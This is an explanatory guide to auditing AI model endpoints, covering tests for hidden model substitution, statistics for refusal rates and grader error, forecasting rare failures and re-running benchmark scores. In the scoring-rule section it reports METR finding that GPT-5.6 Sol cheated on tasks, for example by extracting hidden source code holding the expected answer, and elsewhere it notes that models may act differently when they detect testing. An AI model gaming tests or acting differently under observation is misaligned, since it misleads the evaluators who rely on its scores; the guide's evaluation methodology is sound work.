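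The thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers in 200. If a provider sends a tenth of requests to a substitute model, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model, and the test detects the substitution if enough of them look odd.

Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 endpoints that each served one of two open models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The endpoints' documentation gave no reason to doubt them. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When a tenth of requests were diverted to a substitute, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform. With long answers, it almost never detected that substitution, even when the older release answered a quarter of 400 requests.

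The test's result depends on which configurations count as honest. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition and similar penalties, the test flagged one developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% to 99% of audits, so being flagged doesn't prove that an endpoint is using the wrong weights.

Making a test tolerate honest variation can make it less sensitive. Mei and colleagues recalibrated the rank test and MMD to accept the same honest configurations, and neither detected 10% dilution in short answers. They had adapted both competing tests, giving MMD only two answers per prompt from each source, but MMD also failed in a separate check with ten.

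### Tests for closed models

The rank test and API-TAIL both need the model's weights, so only the developer can run them on a closed model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the official endpoint as the reference. Its method, knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, looks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of the model's knowledge. Models tend to agree on famous facts, and a model answers inconsistently about facts that were rare in its training data. The method uses questions between these extremes, which the model answers the same way each time, whether right or wrong, while other models answer differently.

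The researcher first asks the official endpoint to propose such facts, then queries each one under several settings and keeps those with stable answers. She asks the surviving questions again to measure how often the answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, they changed on 4.3% of 681 questions. To allow for sampling error, she takes the 99% upper confidence bound on that rate, about 6.4%. Finally, she puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint, counts the mismatches, and calculates the probability of seeing at least that many if the true rate were 6.4%. She rejects the endpoint if that probability is below 5%, which here means a mismatch rate of roughly 8% or more.

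Fang and colleagues tested 16 models with 105 to 681 questions each. The method detected all 155 full substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. They later ran 28 more of these checks on a larger set of models, again without a false alarm. With none in 44 checks, the true false alarm rate could still be about 6%. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

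Their method also raised no false alarms in 30 trials across six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and added documents, while MMD wrongly flagged the genuine model in 29. Dilution, where only some requests go to a substitute model, is harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method reached a 95% detection rate only once a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, or a substitute of the same class handled 22% to 55%.

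A much cheaper test is possible when an endpoint returns token probabilities, which is a form of grey-box access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They collect ten responses from each of two endpoints, or ten from one endpoint at each of two times. For each token, they average the log probabilities in each set of responses and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences. They then reshuffle the responses between the two sets to get a p-value, as in the fruit example.

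They tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It gave a changed model a higher statistic than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for MMD, and it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned these probabilities. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that did not offer them in March 2025.

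| Test | Reference | Queries to the endpoint | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Answers from a trusted source | About 250 | Set at 5% | Median of 77% for quantized or watermarked models |
| Rank test | The weights | 100 | Set at 5%, but 6–9% on different hardware | 39–64% for 4-bit versions, 5–13% for 8-bit (averaged over all levels of dilution) |
| API-TAIL | The weights | 200 | At most 6.9% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases of 10% dilution |
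| Knowledge boundary | The official endpoint | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | 0 of 16, then 0 of 28 | 155 of 155 full substitutions |
| Token probabilities | Another endpoint, or earlier readings from the same one | 10 | Depends on the chosen threshold | Ranks changed above unchanged 91.5% of the time |

The tests were tried on different kinds of change, so their detection rates don't show which test is best. Someone studying a closed model can use MMD, knowledge-boundary questions or, where available, token probabilities.

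### Audits of real endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of the smallest model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded that company. A failed test shows only that the answers differed, and the cause could have been quantization or a decoding setting.

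More recent audits have examined unofficial resellers of closed models and found stronger evidence of substitution. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs. The services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries the developers do not serve, without disclosing where they send the requests. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers.

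Zhang and colleagues examined three of the shadow APIs in depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, through Google's own endpoint, but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Because fingerprints are probabilistic, the researchers treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution but not proof. They chose popular services, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14.

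Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, which were the most expensive in the audit. None of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints failed. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This fits a cost-saving motive, though a reseller's added instructions could also explain some of the failures.

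A researcher can avoid most of this risk by buying access directly from the developer. The main remaining risk is that the developer's own endpoint changes.

### When an endpoint changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to this problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51% on the same questions, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 did worse partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when asked. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, these were openly different versions, so the study does not show that OpenAI changed a model in secret. But anyone who wrote only "GPT-4" in a paper left out which version they had used, and readers needed to know that.

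Providers now commonly offer endpoints pinned to one version. Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They counted a suspected change only when their test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None of the providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

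All but three of the changes affected open models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, but GPT-4o changed once on Microsoft's Azure service, and Grok 4 changed once on xAI's own endpoint. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or a new system prompt. A system prompt alone can greatly change a model's behavior. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an improperly modified system prompt three times, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them.

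A researcher whose endpoint returns no probabilities can store a set of knowledge-boundary questions and repeat them at the start and end of her study. If the mismatch rate for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 4% to 10%, she would know that something had changed and should not pool the earlier and later results. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because a small update might not affect the answers to those questions.

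### The missing reference

Unlike an open model, a closed model has no published weights to compare answers against, so the only reference is an endpoint that the developer controls or has authorized. Fang and colleagues say that their method fingerprints the endpoint, not the weights behind it. Their reference for Claude Opus 4.6 was Amazon's cloud service, reached through OpenRouter, so "genuine" Opus 4.6 in their audit means an endpoint that behaves like Amazon's.

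An outsider can therefore show that two endpoints differ, or that one has changed, but not that either serves the model described in the system card. If a developer tested one version and sold another, its own endpoint would still match those of every faithful reseller, and all the comparisons would pass. Even without deception, one name can cover more than one model, as when Claude Opus 4.8 took over the tasks that Claude Fable 5 refused. A provider that recognises audit queries can also treat them differently from ordinary ones.

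To close this gap, the researcher would need evidence from the provider, such as a cryptographic proof of which model ran. Without it, she should attribute her results to the model that a particular endpoint served under a particular name between two dates. She should publish the endpoint, the version identifier and the dates with her results, and keep her reference answers so she can repeat the comparison later.

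## Measure how often a behaviour occurs

Once a researcher has confirmed which endpoint she is testing, she can measure how often its model does something, such as inventing a citation or refusing a harmless request. Suppose she wants to know how often a closed model refuses ordinary questions about medicines. The counts in this running example are invented.

### From a definition to a sample

A researcher measuring refusals needs a rule for what counts as one, because many answers fall between refusing and helping. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sorted answers to harmful requests into refusals, full answers and partial answers, which give limited information with warnings. Gemma 3 12B, one of the four models tested, gave partial answers 14.4% of the time. If the researcher decides only afterwards how to count such answers, her choice could change the measured refusal rate by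 that much.

She also has to say which questions the rate covers. Nobody outside the developers has a list of the questions people ask chatbots about medicines, so she draws 400 at random from a substitute, such as the questions on a public health forum. If she chose the questions herself, she would probably include too many that she expected the model to refuse.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. An estimated rate for the population needs a wider uncertainty interval because the test questions are only a sample of it. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the population, which is what this researcher wants to measure.

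She keeps the settings that ordinary customers get and records them, including any system prompt and the temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the answers vary much less, because this can change the rate itself. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right varies evenly from one third to 1 across questions, so it gets two thirds of them right on average. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, so it gets right the three quarters of questions where its chance was above one half.

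### An interval for the rate

The researcher sends each question once, and an AI grader counts 48 refusals in the 400 answers, or 12%. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent answers is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, from 8.8% to 15.2%. To halve its width, she would need four times as many questions.

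This interval works badly for small samples and for rates near zero. If the model refused 1 question in 20, the interval would run from −4.6% to 14.6%. If it refused none, the interval would shrink to a single point at zero, as if 20 questions had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

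(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 1 refusal in 20, it runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. For 48 in 400, it runs from 9.2% to 15.6%, close to the usual interval.

### Several answers to the same question

A model's answers vary randomly, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each temperature. At temperature 1, the models were inconsistent on 12% to 24% of the requests. At temperature zero, they were still inconsistent on 5% to 12%, though the grader caused some of that. Larsen concludes that one answer per request is not enough to assess safety, which is true when judging a particular request. One answer each is enough to estimate an average rate over many random questions, because the standard error above already includes this randomness.

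Answers to the same question tend to agree, so they carry less information than answers to different questions. If each question gets m answers, making n in total, and two answers to the same question have correlation r, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose the researcher collects five answers to each of her 400 questions, and r is 0.6. Her 2,000 answers are worth 2,000 / 3.4, or about 590 independent ones, so the standard error falls from 1.6 points to 1.3. If she treated all 2,000 as independent, she would wrongly report 0.7. Asking 2,000 different questions once each would cost about the same and would actually reduce the standard error to 0.7. However often she repeats the original 400 questions, her answers can't be worth more than 400 / 0.6, or about 667 independent ones.

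The same problem arises when questions share a source text or are rewordings of one another. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points on it after allowing for the shared passages, and 0.44 points without allowing for them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy that needs no estimate of r. The researcher resamples the questions at random many times, keeping all versions of a question together, and measures how much the rate varies between samples.

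### Comparing two models

A comparison is usually more precise when both models answer the same questions. Suppose a new version of the model refuses 32 of the 400 questions, or 8%, and the two versions' decisions overlap like this:

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version answers** | 344 | 8 |
| **Old version refuses** | 24 | 24 |

If each version had answered its own random set of 400 questions, the four-point difference would have a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or 2.1 points. The 95% interval would run from −0.1 to 8.1 points, so the versions might not differ at all. When both answer the same questions, the standard error is

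√(((b + c)/n − d²) / n)

where b and c are the numbers of questions that only one version refuses, and d is the difference between the two rates. That gives √((32/400 − 0.04²) / 400), or 1.4 points, and an interval from 1.3 to 6.7 points. The new version does refuse less often, at least by the grader's count. This design would suit Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1.

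### Wording, format and temperature

Asking more questions does not reduce an error that affects all of them, such as one caused by a badly worded instruction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested several wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With four of them, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran so long that they were cut off. If those answers had been counted as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance in the average score instead of 2.7%.

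So small changes of wording may matter little, but a format that breaks the scoring can ruin a result. Messing also cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. The researcher should read some raw answers before she trusts a rate, since a grader might count an empty or truncated answer as a refusal. Her forum questions need no added instructions, so she can send them as people wrote them.

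In Messing's safety data, temperature hardly affected the average. But Messing cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points, even at temperature zero.

### Errors by the AI grader

The choice of grader can affect scores much more than wording does. Messing had three AI graders judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between graders over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In this study and one on political ideology, the ordinary standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that included all these sources of variance.

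Collecting more data with a single grader can make the confidence interval less trustworthy, because the interval narrows around that grader's opinion. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. With one grader and one wording, the 95% intervals performed reasonably well on 100 comparisons, but on 2,000 they contained the average over all graders and wordings only 78% of the time.

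The wording of a grader's instructions also affects its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 AI graders 880 items under two equivalent instructions, and the change in wording reduced their consistency on all four tasks. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), minor changes to a grader's prompt shifted its agreement with the reference labels by 1 to 5 points, while changing the temperature shifted it by at most 0.6 points for the one grader tested.

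The researcher therefore has to check her grader against people. Suppose she reads all 400 answers herself and finds 33 real refusals. The grader caught 30 of them and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 367 answers. It matched her labels on 95% of the answers, but its total of 48 refusals was almost 50% too high, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many errors when most answers aren't refusals. A grader with a lower agreement rate can give a more accurate total if its errors cancel out. The grader in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) matched human labels on 93% of 200 items, but it made 8 errors in one direction and 6 in the other, so its total was off by 2.

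She can now report that the model refused 8.25% of the questions, with a Wilson interval from 5.9% to 11.4%, and list the endpoint, version, settings and dates. Ideally a second person would grade some of the answers, since people also disagree about what counts as a refusal.

If she later collects 10,000 more answers, she cannot read them all, but she can correct the grader's count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

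corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the grader flags, here 30/33 or 90.9%. Specificity is the share of other answers that it leaves unflagged, here 349/367 or 95.1%. If the grader flags 12% of the new answers, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.951 − 1) / (0.909 + 0.951 − 1), or about 8.25%.

The interval must also include the uncertainty in those two shares. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. Reading the first 400 answers alone gave 1.4, so the 10,000 extra AI-graded answers barely reduce it. When Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, none was accurate enough for their correction to work better than spending the same human effort on grading a sample.

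Other corrections use the data better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, got steadier results in simulations with PPI++. This method takes the rate in the hand-graded answers and adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's rates on the new answers and on the hand-graded ones. In the refusal example, it would reduce the standard error to about 1.0 point. However, the hand-graded answers must come from the same population as the new ones.

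A correction measured on one model may not work for another. Fiedler scored graders by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. A researcher comparing two versions should therefore read a sample of answers from each.

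### When the model never fails

For rarer and more serious behaviours, the researcher may find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n. With no failures in 300 answers, the limit is about 1%, so a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail about a million times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need about three million answers with no failures, and even that rate would allow 100 failures a day.

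The answers also have to be independent. If the 300 came from 60 prompts with five answers each, and r were again 0.6, they would give only as much information as about 88 independent answers, and the limit would rise to about 3.4%.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using such limits in regulation. A regulator would publish the highest acceptable failure rate and the required confidence in advance, and certify a system only if the upper limit on its failure rate did not exceed the published rate. The paper compares this to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Meeting a limit of one failure per billion answers would require testing three billion answers without finding a failure.

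Using an AI grader makes it harder to show that a model's failure rate is below a low limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a grader should flag answers from a model exactly at the acceptable limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the grader flags 90% of real failures and 5% of sound answers. It would flag 5.85% of answers from a model at the limit and 5% from a perfect one. The researcher would have to detect a difference of 0.85 percentage points, but her estimate of the 5% false-alarm rate, based on 367 answers, has a standard error of 1.1 points.

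She can avoid this by reading every answer the grader flags, which would be about 15 in 300. This removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. If the grader misses a tenth of failures at random, a limit of 1% becomes 1.1%. The grader may miss a larger share of an unfamiliar kind of failure, and she cannot measure that share without examples.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some questions that produced no failure came closer to producing one than others, and a forecast can use this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. Their method has four steps:

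1. Sample some queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as the top 1 in 100,000, to forecast the worst query among 100,000.

A straight line here means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has p = 0.0001 and the top 1 in 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold step multiplies it by 0.75. Two more steps bring it to 3.89, or p = 0.02. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts, although no query in the sample produced it more than about once in 1,000.

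Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average miss on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold, so some errors were very large.

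Most of these tests used the model's token probabilities, which many closed models do not return. An outsider can instead estimate elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, as Jones and colleagues did on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took at least 100 answers per query, so 1,000 queries would require at least 100,000 answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) needs far fewer samples to measure rare failures, estimating probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, it draws them from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, which requires white-box access.

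The forecast also depends on the line staying straight beyond the tested range. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that this assumption fails for several common distributions, including the normal. It also notes that the forecast may be far too low if the sample is missing a dangerous kind of task. For example, 1,000 queries have about a 90% chance of missing a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000, but 100,000 queries would include about ten such requests. Jones and colleagues never tested a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude. They also assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same population, which an outsider can rarely check.

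### Test questions and real use

A rate measured precisely on test questions can still be wrong for real use. Suppose 90 of the 400 forum questions mention overdoses or addictive drugs, and the model refused 27 of these, or 30%. It refused only 6 of the other 310, or 1.9%. If sensitive questions make up 5% of what real users ask about medicines, the rate in real use is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1.9%, or about 3.3%. That is well below the interval of 5.9% to 11.4%. A larger sample from the same forum would narrow the interval without correcting for the forum's higher share of sensitive questions.

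Developers can see the real mix of questions users ask, but Wan and colleagues found that most disclose little about how people use their models. Evaluators with closer ties to developers also struggle to say what their results mean for real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the tested settings. Princeton University researchers point to a growing number of field reports of AI agents that perform differently in deployment than on benchmarks. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

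Public collections of conversations can partly solve this problem. Chatbot Arena, for instance, has published about 100,000 comparisons containing real users' prompts. The researcher can use these prompts instead of forum posts, since people may write differently to a chatbot than to other people. She can also use the collection to estimate the mix of questions. If 10% of its medical questions were sensitive, she would weight her two rates accordingly and get 4.7%.

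But people who visit a site to compare chatbots are not typical users, and they may avoid private medical questions if they know others could read them. Such a collection also leaves out prompts that companies send through their own software, and it goes out of date as people find new uses for the models. Developers may also have trained on it. Messing cites a study by Singh and colleagues (2025) in which access to Chatbot Arena data improved performance on similar prompts by up to 112%, with no matching gain on other tests. A model might therefore refuse fewer of the published questions than of new ones.

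Since the researcher cannot know how often users ask each kind of question, she should publish the refusal rate for each kind as well as the average. Anyone with better usage data, including the developer, can then recalculate the overall rate.

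## Re-run a published benchmark score

A benchmark score is also a measured rate, so a researcher who can get the tasks can measure it again. Her score will rarely match the published one exactly, so she has to work out whether the difference comes from chance, her own set-up or a wrong claim.

Launch pages change after release, as system cards do, so she should first save a dated copy. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that five metrics had changed within about three hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then considered reversing that change because the higher score came from a reasoning level it does not sell, which means nobody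 with an ordinary account could have reproduced it.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Get the same version of the tasks, and count them.
2. Use the same model version, reasoning effort, harness, tools and token limit.
3. Write down the scoring rule before the first run, including what to do about crashed attempts and cheating.
4. Run every task and keep the transcripts.
5. Compare the result with the published figure, task by task if possible.
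6. If chance cannot explain the gap, change one factor at a time until it closes.

### Count the tasks

A benchmark can change while its name stays the same. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether models can do long jobs on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives results for all 108 tasks in the June release, while *RSIAgent* (2026) gives results for an 82-task offline subset of the August release, so their scores are not comparable.

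Token limits and graders change too. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. In January 2026 it fixed one faulty problem and one error in its grader, and adjusted several models' scores.

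Developers sometimes leave tasks out. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding problems from open-source projects, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of them for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 382 of the 477, its score would be 80.1%, or 76.4% if the 23 missing tasks were counted as failures.

A researcher can sometimes spot missing tasks from the score alone, because it must match a whole number of correct answers. The second version of FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, so each answer moves the score by 2.3 points. OpenAI's page gave Astra 97.6% and, at different times, gave Claude Fable 5.1 87.8%, 78% and 83%. None of these scores matches a whole number of correct answers out of 43, but they match 40, 36, 32 and 34 out of 41. Epoch published two of the 50 problems in the first version and scored models on the rest, and a similar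 split would explain the 41. If 41 problems were scored, Fable's apparent fall from 87.8% to 78% was a difference of four correct answers.

### Compare the two runs

Suppose a developer reports 80% on 500 tasks, and the researcher measures 76%. The two scores have standard errors of 1.8 and 1.9 points. If she treats the runs as independent, the difference has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points, so the four-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, so she cannot reject the developer's claim.

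But the runs are not independent, because they used the same 500 tasks. If the developer has published the result for each task, she can line them up:

| | Re-run solves | Re-run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's run solves** | 370 | 30 |
| **Developer's run fails** | 10 | 90 |

The formula for comparing two models on the same questions now gives a standard error of √((40/500 − 0.04²) / 500), or 1.25 points. The same 4-point gap is 3.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time. She also has a list of 30 tasks to check for the cause.

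Without per-task results, she can run the whole test twice herself. If her two runs disagree on about 40 tasks, the total scores of runs with the same set-up will rarely differ by more than 2.5 points by chance. A four-point gap between her score and the published one would then suggest that the developer's set-up differed from hers, provided the developer's scores vary about as much from run to run as hers do.

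### Harness and reasoning effort

The harness can affect a score more than anything else the researcher controls. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize published the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores at six levels of reasoning effort under two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

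| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in effort level as well as harness. The harness accounts for 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

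About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published an investigation of Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI changed both settings together for this headline result, so it does not show how much each contributed.

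The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. The two scores come from different sets of games, since official scores use games that ARC Prize does not publish. The choice of games matters, because with the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different providers might make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

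Harnesses matter most when a model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, an open OpenAI model's scores ranged only from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. The test has just 198 questions, so chance could explain that range.

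Independent scorers often run every model in the same harness, which makes comparisons between models fairer. The academic team behind SWE-bench did this when it tested current models in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has the same policy (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). But a low score in a shared harness does not refute a score that a developer reports from its own harness. To test that claim, the researcher needs the developer's harness.

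### The scoring rule

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts:

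| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How cheating is counted usually matters less on an ordinary benchmark. If a model honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks, cheats on 10 and fails 30, it scores 60% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those tasks are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Sol's estimates vary much more because discarding its cheating left no data for several long tasks, and long tasks largely determine a long time horizon. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

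Fixing the rule in advance stops the researcher from choosing the answer she prefers, but she still has to recognise cheating. If she misses attempts that METR would have caught, her estimate will be higher, even under the same rule.

A rule for partial credit can also change which model wins. Each OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score averages the credit earned, while the binary score counts only tasks with full credit. A model that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero. *OSWorld 2.0* reports these results for models that can take several actions per step:

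| Model | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.7 clearly beats GPT-5.5 on finished tasks but trails it slightly on partial credit. Neither binary score, 20.6% or 18.2%, corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so a researcher trying to reproduce them should first check whether some runs are missing or the scores are averages.

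The grader is also part of the rule. The OSWorld 2.0 team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the parts that software could not check, which made up 11.5% of the total score, and to play the user the model can ask for help. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used a Qwen model for both jobs and also let its system type shell commands, while most official runs relied on the graphical interface. Its scores could therefore differ from the official ones because of the grader, the simulated user or the shell access, rather than the model's capability.

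### Trace the gap

The researcher should first look for failures unrelated to the model's ability. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on 48 of the hardest FrontierMath problems, connection errors interrupted 8 of the attempts. Epoch sent those attempts straight to scoring, which generally marks them wrong, and reported 2%, or one correct answer. Grok would have scored 19% if it had solved all 8 of those problems. That is unlikely, but giving both figures shows how much the errors could have affected the score.

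Some errors are harder to see. Epoch AI found that one way of accessing an open OpenAI model dropped the reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels performed the same. Other providers cut answers short before the stated limit. This shows up in transcripts, so they are worth keeping.

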